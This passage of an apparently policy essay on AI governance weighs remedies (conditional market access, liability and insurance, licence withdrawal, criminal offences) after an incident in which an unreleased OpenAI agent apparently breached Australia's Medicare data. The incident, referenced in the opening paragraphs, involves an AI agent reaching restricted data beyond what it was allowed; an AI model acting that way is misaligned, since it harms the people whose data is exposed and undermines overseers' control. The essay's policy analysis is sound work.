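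Australia had few legal remedies. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime there, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or someone in it was at fault, which the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls "very difficult" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Extradition would not help without a suspect. A civil claim could recover the cost of repairs, but the known damage was small. Australia also could not easily hold the United States responsible, because international law does not normally attribute a private company's acts to its home government.

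In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November, according to HeadTopics, OpenAI was not expected to face any. OpenAI apologised. The Straits Times (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend the hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon, who said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

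Australia's best leverage was commercial. According to TimesLIVE, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in planned data centres that would be among the country's largest and were still awaiting government approval. But a government that wants the investment will hesitate to use that leverage. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes Australia as trying to punish AI firms without driving them away.

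A treaty could have set a reporting deadline, given each government a staffed contact point in place of a public inbox, and obliged the United States to make OpenAI pay for the response. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, but a treaty could also have required them to enforce an Australian penalty.

### Weighing the penalties

Conditional market access depends less on the developer's home government than any other remedy. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states to open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. Trade law leaves some room for such conditions. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect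 sea turtles, although AI services come under a different agreement.

The condition should cover everything a company trains and tests, because the agent in the Australian case was not on sale anywhere. The countries imposing it would bear part of the burden, since their hospitals and businesses could lose a useful product. A single country would probably give in first, but a large group could hold out longer, though it would have to expect American retaliation.

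Liability suits accidents with identifiable victims, but companies can owe more than they own. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $10 billion to lose, its expected liability is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million,

so liability gives it reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance reduces it, because the insurer has to pay beyond the company's own assets and so has a reason to inspect the company and charge careless ones more.

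One possible model for AI liability is the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, which makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requires insurance. But insurers know far more about reactors than about frontier models, and in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary company policies. Governments would probably have to cover the largest losses, and no insurance could compensate for a catastrophe that left no survivors.

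Regulators can revoke a licence faster than a court can decide a lawsuit, and they do not need proof of damage. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States, Boeing's home country, did the same. American airlines could not fly it for about 20 months. But officials might never dare to withdraw an AI model that millions of people use at work. They would find it easier to suspend permission for the next training run and leave existing services alone.

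Of the remedies in this section, only criminal penalties can put an executive in prison. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia is considering an offence for cases in which a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls the proposal a world first. That may be true for AI, but Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011, and Australia introduced its own in 2024. Under both, a company can defend itself by showing that it had proper procedures. A treaty's safety measures could define what counts as reasonable steps for AI.

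The offence is still a proposal. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that suggested it, but the recommendations are for officials to consider new rules, and they set no reporting duty or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

Threatening engineers with prison for accidents could lead them to hide them. OpenAI found the Australian breach by searching its own records, and a company that feared prosecution might not search. Australia plans some protection for companies that report in time, according to HeadTopics. It would make sense to reserve prison for deliberate acts such as faking test results, concealing a training run or leaking weights, and to deal with honest failures through fines, liability and licences.

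### Speech, research and small developers

Llerena's concern about free speech is most serious for published model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, an American appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether it also protects weights. If it does, a treaty could not remove that protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

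Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules would restrict what a model does and leave scientists free to publish their ideas. People do not read weights as they read an essay, and a court might accept a narrow rule for a few models that had failed tests for mass harm. Researchers could study those models at secure sites. But a researcher who needs permission from the developer or a regulator is less free to criticise either. The rule would do less damage to research if an independent body granted access.

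One reason regulation may entrench large firms is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small ones. If tests, audits and insurance cost $10 million per model, they add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. A compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and public institutes could test the others' models free of charge. Penalties should also avoid falling disproportionately on small companies. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its annual sales, while a very large company would never pay more than 3 per cent.

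Conditional market access could make the problem worse if every country demanded its own audit, because only the largest companies could afford dozens of them. The parties could prevent this by recognising each other's audits, so that a small developer would need to pass only once to sell in every member state.
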